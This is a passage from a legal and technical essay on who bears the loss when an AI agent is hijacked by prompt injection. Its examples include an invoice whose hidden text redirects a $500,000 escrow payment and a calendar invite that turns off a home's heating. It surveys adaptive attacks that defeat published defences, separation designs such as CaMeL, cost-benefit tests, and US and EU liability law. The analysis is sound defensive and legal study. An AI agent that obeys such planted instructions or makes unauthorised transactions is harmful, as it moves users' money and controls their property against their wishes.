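Precautions can change either the model or the system around it. A model-level defence is training or filtering meant to make the model recognise and ignore planted instructions. An architectural safeguard is a limit outside the model, such as a payment cap in ordinary software, that holds even if an attacker fools the model.

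### Teaching the model to resist

Researchers who proposed model-level defences usually tested them on fixed collections of known attacks, and many reported that almost no attacks succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) put 12 published defences through a harder test by letting the attacker adapt to each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attackers with ample computing power that revised their text over many rounds based on how the defended system responded. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

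The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences mainly guard against users who try to extract forbidden content. The table gives results for defences against planted instructions.

| Type of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
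| Training on sample attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | PromptGuard, Protect AI Detector, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three and 71% for PIGuard |
| A second run of the model, to see whether the document itself is causing the actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked |

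On a selected group of scenarios, the automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them got through every time.

These rates overstate the danger to any one firm, because the automated attacker could see a filter's confidence score after each attempt. A thief who emails an invoice to an escrow firm learns only whether the money arrives, though the thief could buy the same product and practise on it in private. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and that seems the right way for a jury to treat them. A firm might be careless to leave out a cheap filter, but a filter alone is poor protection for a bank account.

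### The results for 2026 models

Models have since become much harder to fool. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in the company's internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, then tried 1,810 attacks on GPT-6 Astra, selected from contests it had held earlier in the year, including some aimed at unauthorised financial transactions. An attacker who made 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark.

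A developer would want the jury to hear that 99.79% of test attacks failed. The client's expert could reply that if 0.21% of real attacks succeeded, a thief who sent a malicious invoice to 1,000 firms would get through at about two of them. Documents are also a more dangerous route than chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent processed.

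Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. VentureBeat reported that in a test Anthropic published in February 2026, the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt even with safeguards on. These figures come from older models and different tests, so they don't establish GPT-6 Astra's failure rate.

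The newest results also have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified. Gray Swan used a fixed set of human-written attacks that predated GPT-6 Astra's release, and OpenAI's internal test uses the same kind of automated attacker that the company used in training. The improvement is real, but an attacker who studied this model might achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

### How CaMeL keeps an invoice from giving orders

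*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps instructions apart from data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids that problem by separating the two outside the model. It uses two language models, together with ordinary software that carries out the plan. An escrow agent built this way would work as follows:

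1. An employee asks the agent to pay the day's invoices. A planning model sees this request but no invoices. It writes a short program to fetch each invoice, extract the payee, account number and amount, and make the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs details from an invoice, it passes the text to a reading model, which has no tools and can only return information.
3. The software labels each detail with its source and with who is allowed to receive it. The planning model can refer to "the account number", much as a spreadsheet formula refers to a cell, but never sees what the invoice contains.
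4. Before each payment, the software checks the details and their labels against a policy written in advance. The policy might allow payments only to accounts already in the firm's ledger, and require an employee's approval for any other.

The hidden order to send $500,000 can't add a payment to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before anything read the invoice. The order could still cause the reading model to report the thief's account number as the supplier's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant has to email the day's schedule to its user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't make the assistant write to a stranger, but it can change what the assistant tells the boss.

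Much of the protection in the escrow case comes from the policy check in step 4, because an invoice thief wants to change the account number. If a developer separated the two models but let the agent pay any account number the reading model returned, the agent could still lose the client's money. The check would also catch a forged bill with no hidden text, if the forger's account was not in the ledger.

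Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The protected agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text by which model developers usually charge. CaMeL's designers showed that some information could still leak through side channels, meaning clues in how the system behaves.

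Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security firm, warn against too much confidence in such results. Researchers have tested architectural safeguards mostly on fixed attacks, and the same kind of testing made model-level defences look so strong. The team therefore ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks every action an agent proposes against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut the average success rate of the benchmark's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to beat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one type of adaptive attack, so it is only modest support for Progent. We still have good reason to expect architectural safeguards to last longer than model-level defences. A thief can beat a filter with persuasive wording alone, but getting past a list of approved accounts requires finding a permitted payment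 that also benefits the thief.

### Six designs and what they give up

CaMeL is an example of one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six rest on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

| Design | How an escrow agent would use it | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches an employee's request to an item on a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't read invoices |
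| Plan, then execute | The model settles on its actions before it opens any invoice | The agent can't change its plan, and planted text can still alter an amount or account number |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each invoice and returns only a number or a yes or no | The agent can't use information that doesn't fit the permitted answers |
| Dual model | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads the invoices | The planning model can't react to anything unexpected in an invoice |
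| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any invoice is opened, as in CaMeL | The developer has to rebuild the agent, and it costs more to run |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The agent loses some context, with little protection against a malicious invoice |

The designs are deliberately restrictive because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They look instead for narrower agents that can still do useful work. This approach suits an escrow firm, whose agent does much the same job every day, better than it suits a personal assistant, whose user may want it to read an unexpected email and decide what to do.

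An agent that remembers earlier tasks needs further protection, because text it stored on Monday could influence a payment on Thursday. *SPA* (2026) extends planning first to such agents by keeping the restrictions attached to stored data, but stronger enforcement again makes the agent less useful.

### Meta's Rule of Two and some plain limits

A firm that can't redesign its agent can still check what it has connected the agent to. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

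- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. The escrow agent has all three. The firm could limit the input by accepting invoices only from verified senders, although a thief might break into a supplier's email account. It could instead require an employee to confirm certain payments. Cutting the agent off from the bank would be safe but would defeat the purpose of having it.

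Meta acknowledges that an agent following the rule can still fail, for example because a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also says the rule fits badly where an agent runs in the background and human approval would be disruptive.

Several effective limits need no new research. If the agent's bank credentials work only for payments to approved accounts, it can't pay a thief whose account isn't approved. Many firms give an agent the same broad credentials as an employee, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions the agent is authorised to take. A payment cap limits the size of a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. The cap has to cover the total paid in a day, or an agent could split $500,000 into ten payments, as the one in the earlier example did.

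Human approval works only while people pay attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An employee who has to approve 60 payments a day will probably stop reading them, but could properly check the two or three that go to new accounts.

It also matters whether software enforces the approval or the model is only instructed to ask for it. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult workplace tasks, with and without a written policy on when to seek the user's confirmation. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files to catch the models' own mistakes, so they don't measure resistance to attackers. But if a model sometimes fails to ask even without an attacker, a firm should not rely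 on it to ask when a hidden instruction tells it not to. Payment software that holds the money until an employee approves doesn't depend on the model asking.

| Safeguard | Cost in usefulness | Cost in money | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Small, if the model still does legitimate tasks well | Paid first by the model developer | None for the firm |
| Filter | Blocks some harmless documents | Usually modest | Someone has to check what it blocks |
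| Separation, as in CaMeL | Seven fewer tasks completed in every 100 on AgentDojo | Rebuilding the agent, and about 2.8 times as many tokens | Occasional approvals when the policy stops a payment |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can't handle exceptions | Mostly set-up | Someone has to keep the list of accounts current |
| Payment cap | Large genuine payments are delayed | Mostly set-up | Approval of payments above the cap |
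| Human approval | Payments wait for a person | Staff time | High, and less effective the more often the agent asks |

### Weighing the cost against the risk

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with the Hand formula, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability times the loss, or B < P × L. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours.

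Jurors seldom see the formula, because judges usually tell them only to consider what a reasonable person would have done. But the Restatement (Third) lists the same three factors, and the formula helps test an expert's claim that a safeguard was worth having.

Suppose attacks succeed against 2% of deployers like the escrow firm each year, and each theft costs $500,000. The developer could separate data from instructions for $2,000 per deployer a year, which would cut the success rate to 0.2%. The firm could add a payment cap for $300 a year, which would halve the loss from each theft. These figures are invented, but the method would be the same with real ones.

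| Safeguards in place | Expected loss per deployer each year | Annual cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Payment cap | 2% × $250,000 = $5,000 | $300 | $5,300 |
| Separation | 0.2% × $500,000 = $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Both | 0.2% × $250,000 = $500 | $2,300 | $2,800 |

Separation alone saves $9,000 a year, and the cap alone saves $5,000. A defendant would object that these sums count some of the same losses twice, so it is fairer to measure what each safeguard saves when the other is already in place. If the firm has a cap, separation reduces the expected loss from $5,000 to $500, which saves $4,500 at a cost of $2,000. If the developer has separated data from instructions, the cap reduces the expected loss from $1,000 to $500, which saves $500 at a cost of $300.

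Reasonable care would require both a safer agent from the developer and a payment cap from the firm, so neither can excuse its own failure by pointing to the other's. The calculation includes the client's entire loss, even though the money belongs to the client rather than to the developer or the firm.

The division of work also fits what each company knows. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that model developers can shape an agent's underlying safety but have limited insight into how businesses will use it. Companies closer to that use know more about it but have less opportunity to change the model's behaviour. The escrow firm probably couldn't rebuild the agent, but it knows how large its ordinary payments are, so it is best placed to choose the cap.

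The case for separation is fairly robust. With the cap in place, separation would be worth $2,000 even if it cut the rate of successful attacks to just under 1.2% rather than 0.2%, so adaptive attackers could do a good deal better than the benchmarks suggest without changing the result. The case for adding a cap to a well-designed agent is weaker. A $600 cap would easily pass the test on an unprotected agent but fail on one with separation. The firm's duty to add a cap could then depend on what it reasonably believed about the product it had bought.

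The probability of a theft is the most uncertain figure. Benchmarks can't supply it because they measure how often attacks work, not how often anyone attacks. Gray Swan's 8.5% would produce the 2% in this example only if attackers made a similar effort against nearly one deployer in four each year. If the probability were 1% and separation still stopped nine attacks in ten, separation would narrowly pass, saving $2,250 with the cap in place, while the cap would narrowly fail, saving $250 with separation in place. To estimate the probability, both sides would need evidence from insurers, banks or the developer's incident records.

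### When few competitors use the safeguard

The developer may respond that few competing products separate data from instructions. Industry practice is relevant to reasonable care, but courts must in the end decide what care requires, as Hand wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so they missed the weather forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Radios weren't yet standard on such tugs, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

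How much the decision helps the client depends on the safeguard. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and so are payment caps and lists of approved accounts. Businesses used these controls on human employees long before they had AI agents. A firm that gave an agent more freedom than it would give a new clerk would get little help from arguing that other firms did the same.

It is harder to say whether reasonable care requires CaMeL, because it was published only in 2025, requires developers to rebuild their agents, and is supported mostly by benchmark results. A developer that sold a copy of its agent in 2024 could hardly have been careless for not using it. A developer selling a new payment agent in December 2026 has had time to consider it and also has simpler options, such as Progent, which can sit between an existing agent and its tools without changing how the agent works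 internally.

Because the escrow firm chooses the agent but the client loses the money, an industry could neglect a worthwhile precaution for years. This weakens the developer's best argument from custom, which is that competitors would already be selling the safeguard if it were really worth $4,500 and cost only $2,000. That argument is sound when the people choosing a product also suffer the losses. Courts generally let doctors' customary practice define reasonable care in malpractice cases, but they have rarely done the same for software developers.

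Industry custom can also help the client. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of prompt-injection tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, reported on a large public prompt-injection competition. A developer that sold a payment agent without testing it against hidden instructions would have done less than the industry's leading companies do. Meta's rule is good evidence that other companies could have known of the precaution, although it does not bind them.

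### When a safeguard makes the agent less useful

A safeguard can also be unreasonable because it destroys the product's usefulness. An agent that asks permission for every step saves little labour, which is a loss to the firm and perhaps to clients who would otherwise pay lower fees. The Hand formula accounts for this loss because the burden of a precaution includes lost usefulness as well as the expense of installing it.

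In the escrow example, if the firm already has a cap, separation saves $4,500 a year and costs $2,000, so it is worthwhile unless the agent's reduced usefulness costs the firm more than $2,500. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 invoices a year, and separation causes it to fail on seven more in every 100, roughly the difference CaMeL made on AgentDojo. Employees would have to process those 350 invoices by hand. At $5 each, that would cost $1,750, and separation would still be worthwhile. With 10,000 invoices, the extra work would cost $3,500, which is above the $2,500 threshold.

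A developer would have to support such figures with evidence about its own product. The drop on AgentDojo was measured across a mix of tasks, and an agent that only pays invoices might lose less. A firm that handles twice as many invoices may also have more money to steal. The objection is more convincing for a general assistant, because a design that stops it from acting on what it reads would remove much of its value.

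Even if separation costs too much, the client can use a cheaper safeguard, such as payment software that holds payments to new accounts until an employee confirms them by phone. A developer that rejected separation as impractical would need to explain why its product didn't offer that hold, and a firm that turned the hold off would need to explain why.

With both separation and a cap in the example, each year one deployer in 500 would still lose $250,000 to theft. If no further precaution was worth its cost, neither the developer nor the firm was careless, and the client couldn't recover that loss in negligence. It would have to rely on its contract with the firm, or on a claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness. IMDA's working group left open who should bear a loss when everyone has taken the relevant safeguards and an agent still causes harm.

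## Product liability for an agent that can be hijacked

A person injured by a defective product can often recover damages even if the seller took great care, and needs no contract with the seller. A product liability claim is about whether the agent itself was defective, while a negligence claim is about the developer's conduct, such as how it tested the agent and which warnings it ignored.

Product liability seems to suit the escrow client, who never dealt with the developer and can't see its files. But the claim works only against sellers, so the client could sue the developer and perhaps a distributor, but not the escrow firm, which only used the agent. Courts also bar recovery for pure economic loss more consistently in product cases than in negligence cases.

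That bar does not apply in a second hypothetical case. A homeowner uses an agent to manage a calendar and a heating system. A stranger sends a calendar invitation with hidden text that makes the agent turn off the heating in January, and the pipes burst and flood the house.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans, such as a crack in one bottle. Liability for it is truly strict, so the maker is liable even if it was careful. Such defects rarely matter for software because every copy is the same, but a release might qualify if an engineer accidentally deleted the payment check from it.

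A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have made it safer and their absence leaves it unreasonably dangerous. Courts generally don't accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design that the seller could reasonably have adopted.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's plans, so every copy has it. A hijacked agent will nearly always raise the question of whether its design was defective, because every copy is vulnerable to the same planted text.

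### Is an agent a product?

The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, along with other things that people sell and use in a similar way. Software does not fit this definition easily. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a formula New Jersey courts used to assess defendants awaiting trial was not a product, partly because it supplied only information and recommendations.

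*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is more favourable to claimants. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let the product liability claim proceed insofar as it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Ramakrishnan lists later suits against Character Technologies and OpenAI, but no appeals court appears to have decided whether an AI agent is a product.

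The escrow developer would have a harder time than a chatbot company arguing that it supplied only words, because the client is complaining about a bank transfer. Its better argument is that an agent running on the developer's servers is a service rather than a product. That is plausible if it built the agent for one firm, but if it sold the same agent to thousands of businesses, it looks much more like a manufacturer.

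### Proving that a safer design was possible

In many states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. In California, by contrast, once the claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Collins v. Navistar, Inc.*, Justice Hoch (2013) lists five factors for the jury to weigh, and the escrow parties could argue about each.

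| Factor | The client's argument | The developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the harm | One payment can empty an account | The firm chose which account to connect |
| Likelihood of the harm | Criminals already forge invoices, and agents are known to follow planted text | There are few confirmed thefts of this kind |
| Feasibility of a safer design when the agent was made | Researchers had published designs that stop outside text from triggering payments | Nobody had proved those designs in commercial use |
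| Cost of the safer design | It costs less than the thefts it would prevent | The developer would have to rebuild the agent |
| Disadvantages of the safer design | Most payments would go through as before | The agent would complete fewer tasks |

The jury would weigh much the same costs and risks as in a negligence case, so strict liability for a bad design is less strict than its name suggests. If the agent had every safeguard worth its cost and a theft still happened, the agent would not be defective under this test, and the client would lose both this claim and the negligence claim.

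California also allows a claimant to show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An ordinary homeowner would not expect a calendar invitation to turn off the heating. But courts reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and a developer would argue that few jurors know how a language model handles text.

### The concrete and the windshield

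*Collins* explains why a criminal's involvement may matter less in a product case. In December 1997, a 15-year-old threw a chunk of concrete of about two and a half pounds at a truck on a California freeway. It went through the windshield and left the driver, William Collins, with severe brain injuries. Collins and his wife sued the truck's maker, Navistar, arguing that a more sloping windshield would have deflected the concrete.

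The trial judge gave the jury a version of instruction 433, which excuses a careless defendant if the later crime was unforeseeable. The jurors decided, 11 to 1, that Navistar could not have foreseen that someone would take advantage of its design to commit such an act, so they never considered whether the windshield was defective.

The appeals court ordered a new trial. Hoch reasoned that a manufacturer has to foresee the risk of harm, not the particular act that causes it. If a truck is likely to meet flying objects of a certain size, its windshield should withstand them, whether they fall from a gravel truck or are thrown by a teenager. Hoch added that the instruction made no sense on these facts, because the boy was throwing concrete at random vehicles and did not choose this truck because of the angle of its windshield.

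An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice exploits the agent's design, so the escrow developer could argue that instruction 433 fits its case even though it did not fit Navistar's. That argument should fail because Hoch's reasoning about foreseeable risk does not depend on the criminal's motive, and a manufacturer should not gain a defence because criminals have noticed the defect in its product.

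The developer could find more help in the cases that Hoch distinguished. In Nebraska, a tyre failed and left a motorist stranded, and a stranger murdered her. In Illinois, a robber shot a security guard whose two-way radio had failed. Neither manufacturer was liable. Navistar's windshield, however, had failed to give the protection it was there to provide. The developer would say that its agent exists to pay invoices rather than to stop thieves.

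But the tyre and the radio only exposed someone to a criminal, whereas the agent makes the harmful payment itself. Hoch also relied on *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), in which a drunk driver hit a phone booth whose jammed door had allegedly trapped a man inside. California's highest court let the man's claims against the companies responsible for the booth continue, even though a phone booth isn't a security device either.

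*Collins* also suggests how the parties might prove their cases. The claimants' expert tested a more sloping windshield and found that the rock skipped off it, although Navistar disputed the test's assumptions. No maker of heavy trucks used that design, but the court still wanted a jury to consider it. The escrow client's expert could run the malicious invoice through a version of the agent with an architectural safeguard. The court also allowed Navistar's statistician to testify that such accidents were extremely rare, so the developer could offer statistics on how rarely such attacks succeed.

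### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Sometimes a victim can't identify the flaw in a product. If the steering locks on a new car, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part failed, as long as such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence cases about AI models. A victim's case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or crime, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect.

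Paying a forged bill doesn't closely resemble a crime, so the client would have to rely on legitimate expectations. Nobody who hires an escrow firm expects its software to follow instructions from strangers. But careful manufacturers rarely produce cars whose steering locks up, while even careful developers produce agents that someone can fool, so a successful attack is weaker evidence of carelessness than locked steering. The loss might also be due to the firm's own settings.

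The rule should cover some tricked agents but not all. If one crude sentence in an invoice led the agent to send $500,000 and nothing outside the model checked the payment, the client's case should reach a jury, because a competent developer could easily have prevented the loss. If an attacker spent weeks finding a gap in a well-protected agent, the theft is weak evidence that the developer was careless. The developer usually has the records that would show which kind of case it is, so it is fair to let the client rely on the inference of carelessness until the developer produces them.

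Ramakrishnan is also one of two scholars leading the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to set out principles for courts and legislatures. The Institute publishes the Restatements, so its conclusions may be influential. But the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would apply to the flooded house but not the escrow client's missing money.

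### Bills that would cover financial loss

The US Supreme Court explained the usual objection to such claims in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. It held that contract law should govern when a product merely costs its buyer money. Many state courts agree. Many courts would dismiss the escrow client's claim even if the client argued that it bought nothing from the developer and had no chance to negotiate a contract.

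The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove that obstacle. It would treat AI systems as products and define harm to include "financial or reputational injury". A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. Bexis (2025), writing for lawyers who defend product cases, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

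The bill would require plaintiffs who claim careless design to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the product's design was manifestly unreasonable. It does not define the "defective condition" that triggers strict liability, so judges would have to decide whether to require an alternative design for those claims too. It would let juries infer a defect from a malfunction if the malfunction was not solely due to other causes. The escrow client could argue that the attacker was only one of the causes.

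The bill's section on who may sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, so a company that had lost money from escrow might not be able to sue. A court would also have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. The escrow firm would probably escape liability under the bill even if it had carelessly removed a payment cap, as long as it used the agent as the developer intended. The client could presumably still sue the firm on their contract.

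The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action. Members of Congress have also proposed other approaches:

- A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
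- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Hawley had said it would cover reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

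Trahan's draft sounds closest to what the escrow client needs. The Hawley-Murphy bill might not help, because recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, and an agent that pays a false invoice with valid credentials may not have hacked anything. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough.

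### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly makes software a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A company that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, the product's foreseeable uses, and the effects of other products connected to it. If a calendar invitation can make an agent act against its user, the agent could well fail that test. However, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

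Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after they released the product, unless it results from software under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that can send updates to an agent counts as having control, so it can't ignore new attacks after the sale. It can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that defence is of little use when the weakness is as well known as prompt injection.

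The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose it, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

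Under article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, that act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The homeowner could therefore recover the full cost of the flood from the agent's developer, even though a stranger planted the instruction. The developer could reduce that sum only by proving that the homeowner, or someone the homeowner was responsible for, was at fault. But article 13 applies only if there is a defect, so the developer could still argue that the agent was not defective because nobody was entitled to expect it to withstand such an unusual attack.

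The model developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design, for example because the agent's developer let the model control the heating without limits. No manufacturer can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company that is an escrow client cannot. An individual can claim only if there was death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Financial losses count only if they result from one of these harms. The thief moved the escrow client's money without destroying any property, and under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability.

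| What the hijacked agent does | American product liability today | AI LEAD Act, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the escrow client's money to a thief | Usually barred as pure economic loss | Covered, at least for an individual | Probably not covered |
| Floods a private house by turning off the heating | Covered if the agent is a product | Covered | Covered |
| Deletes a person's family photographs | Uncertain, because data may not count as property | Probably covered as property damage | Covered |
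| Sends a person's private emails to an outsider | Usually not covered | Possibly covered as reputational injury or distress | Not covered unless it causes a listed harm |

Data leaks are an important gap in product liability, since EchoLeak would have let an attacker copy data without destroying it. A European victim of a leak would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims under national law, including claims for purely financial loss where that law allows them. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An escrow client in Europe therefore depends on its contract and national law. French courts compensate purely financial loss fairly readily, while German courts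 usually require a special ground.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the product liability directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft statute in September 2025, but each country must have legislation in force by the deadline. If a country misses it, a homeowner there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court would have to apply the older national rules, interpreting them as consistently with the directive as possible.

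## Dividing the loss between attacker, developer, deployer and user

Suppose a jury finds that carelessness by both the developer and the escrow firm helped the thief take the client's $500,000. The thief is more to blame than either company but will pay nothing. American states differ on whether the companies or the client should bear the thief's share of the loss.

The client can avoid much of this difficulty by suing the firm for breach of contract. An escrow firm that pays out money contrary to its instructions has usually broken its contract, and it then owes the whole sum regardless of the thief's share of the fault. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court read that state's fault-sharing statute as covering torts, not contracts. The division of fault therefore matters most if the firm can't pay, if its contract limits what it owes, or if the client sues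 the developer, with which it has no contract.

### Shares of fault, and who has to pay them

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each responsible person a percentage of the blame, and a careless claimant's percentage reduces the award. The older rule of contributory negligence denied any recovery to a claimant who was even slightly careless. The escrow client did nothing careless, so its percentage of the blame is zero.

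Who pays depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, and the victim bears any share that nobody can collect. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one of the liable parties. That party can then seek contribution, which is reimbursement from the others for what it paid beyond its share. If one defendant is bankrupt or missing, the others bear the shortfall. Most states have abolished or restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s.

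Where liability is several, how much the client recovers depends on whether the jury assigns the thief a share of the fault, which it can do even if the thief is not in court. Indiana's statute requires jurors to consider everyone who contributed to the harm, whether or not they could have been sued. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) cites an Arizona case in which a bar's carelessness was weighed against the fault of an unidentified attacker.

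The American Law Institute proposed a special rule for such cases in 2000, in section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability. Under this rule, a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong such as assault or theft) must pay the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own.

Suppose the jury puts 60% of the fault on the attacker, 25% on the developer and 15% on the escrow firm.

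| Rule | Most the developer could owe | Most the firm could owe | Most the client can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, with the attacker counted | $125,000 | $75,000 | $200,000 |
| Section 14 | $425,000 | $375,000 | $500,000 |
| Several liability, with the attacker left out | $312,500 | $187,500 | $500,000 |

The figures for section 14 overlap because both companies are liable for the attacker's $300,000 share, which the client can collect only once. When a court leaves the attacker out of the allocation, it divides the whole loss between the companies in proportion to their own fault, 25 to 15.

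If both companies can pay, the last two rules may well produce the same result. Whichever company had paid the attacker's $300,000 share would seek contribution from the other. If a court split that share in proportion to the companies' fault, the developer would bear $312,500 in total and the escrow firm $187,500. But if the escrow firm is bankrupt, the client could still collect $425,000 from the developer under section 14, compared with only $312,500 if the attacker had been left out of the apportionment.

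### Why Indiana and Utah count the criminal's share

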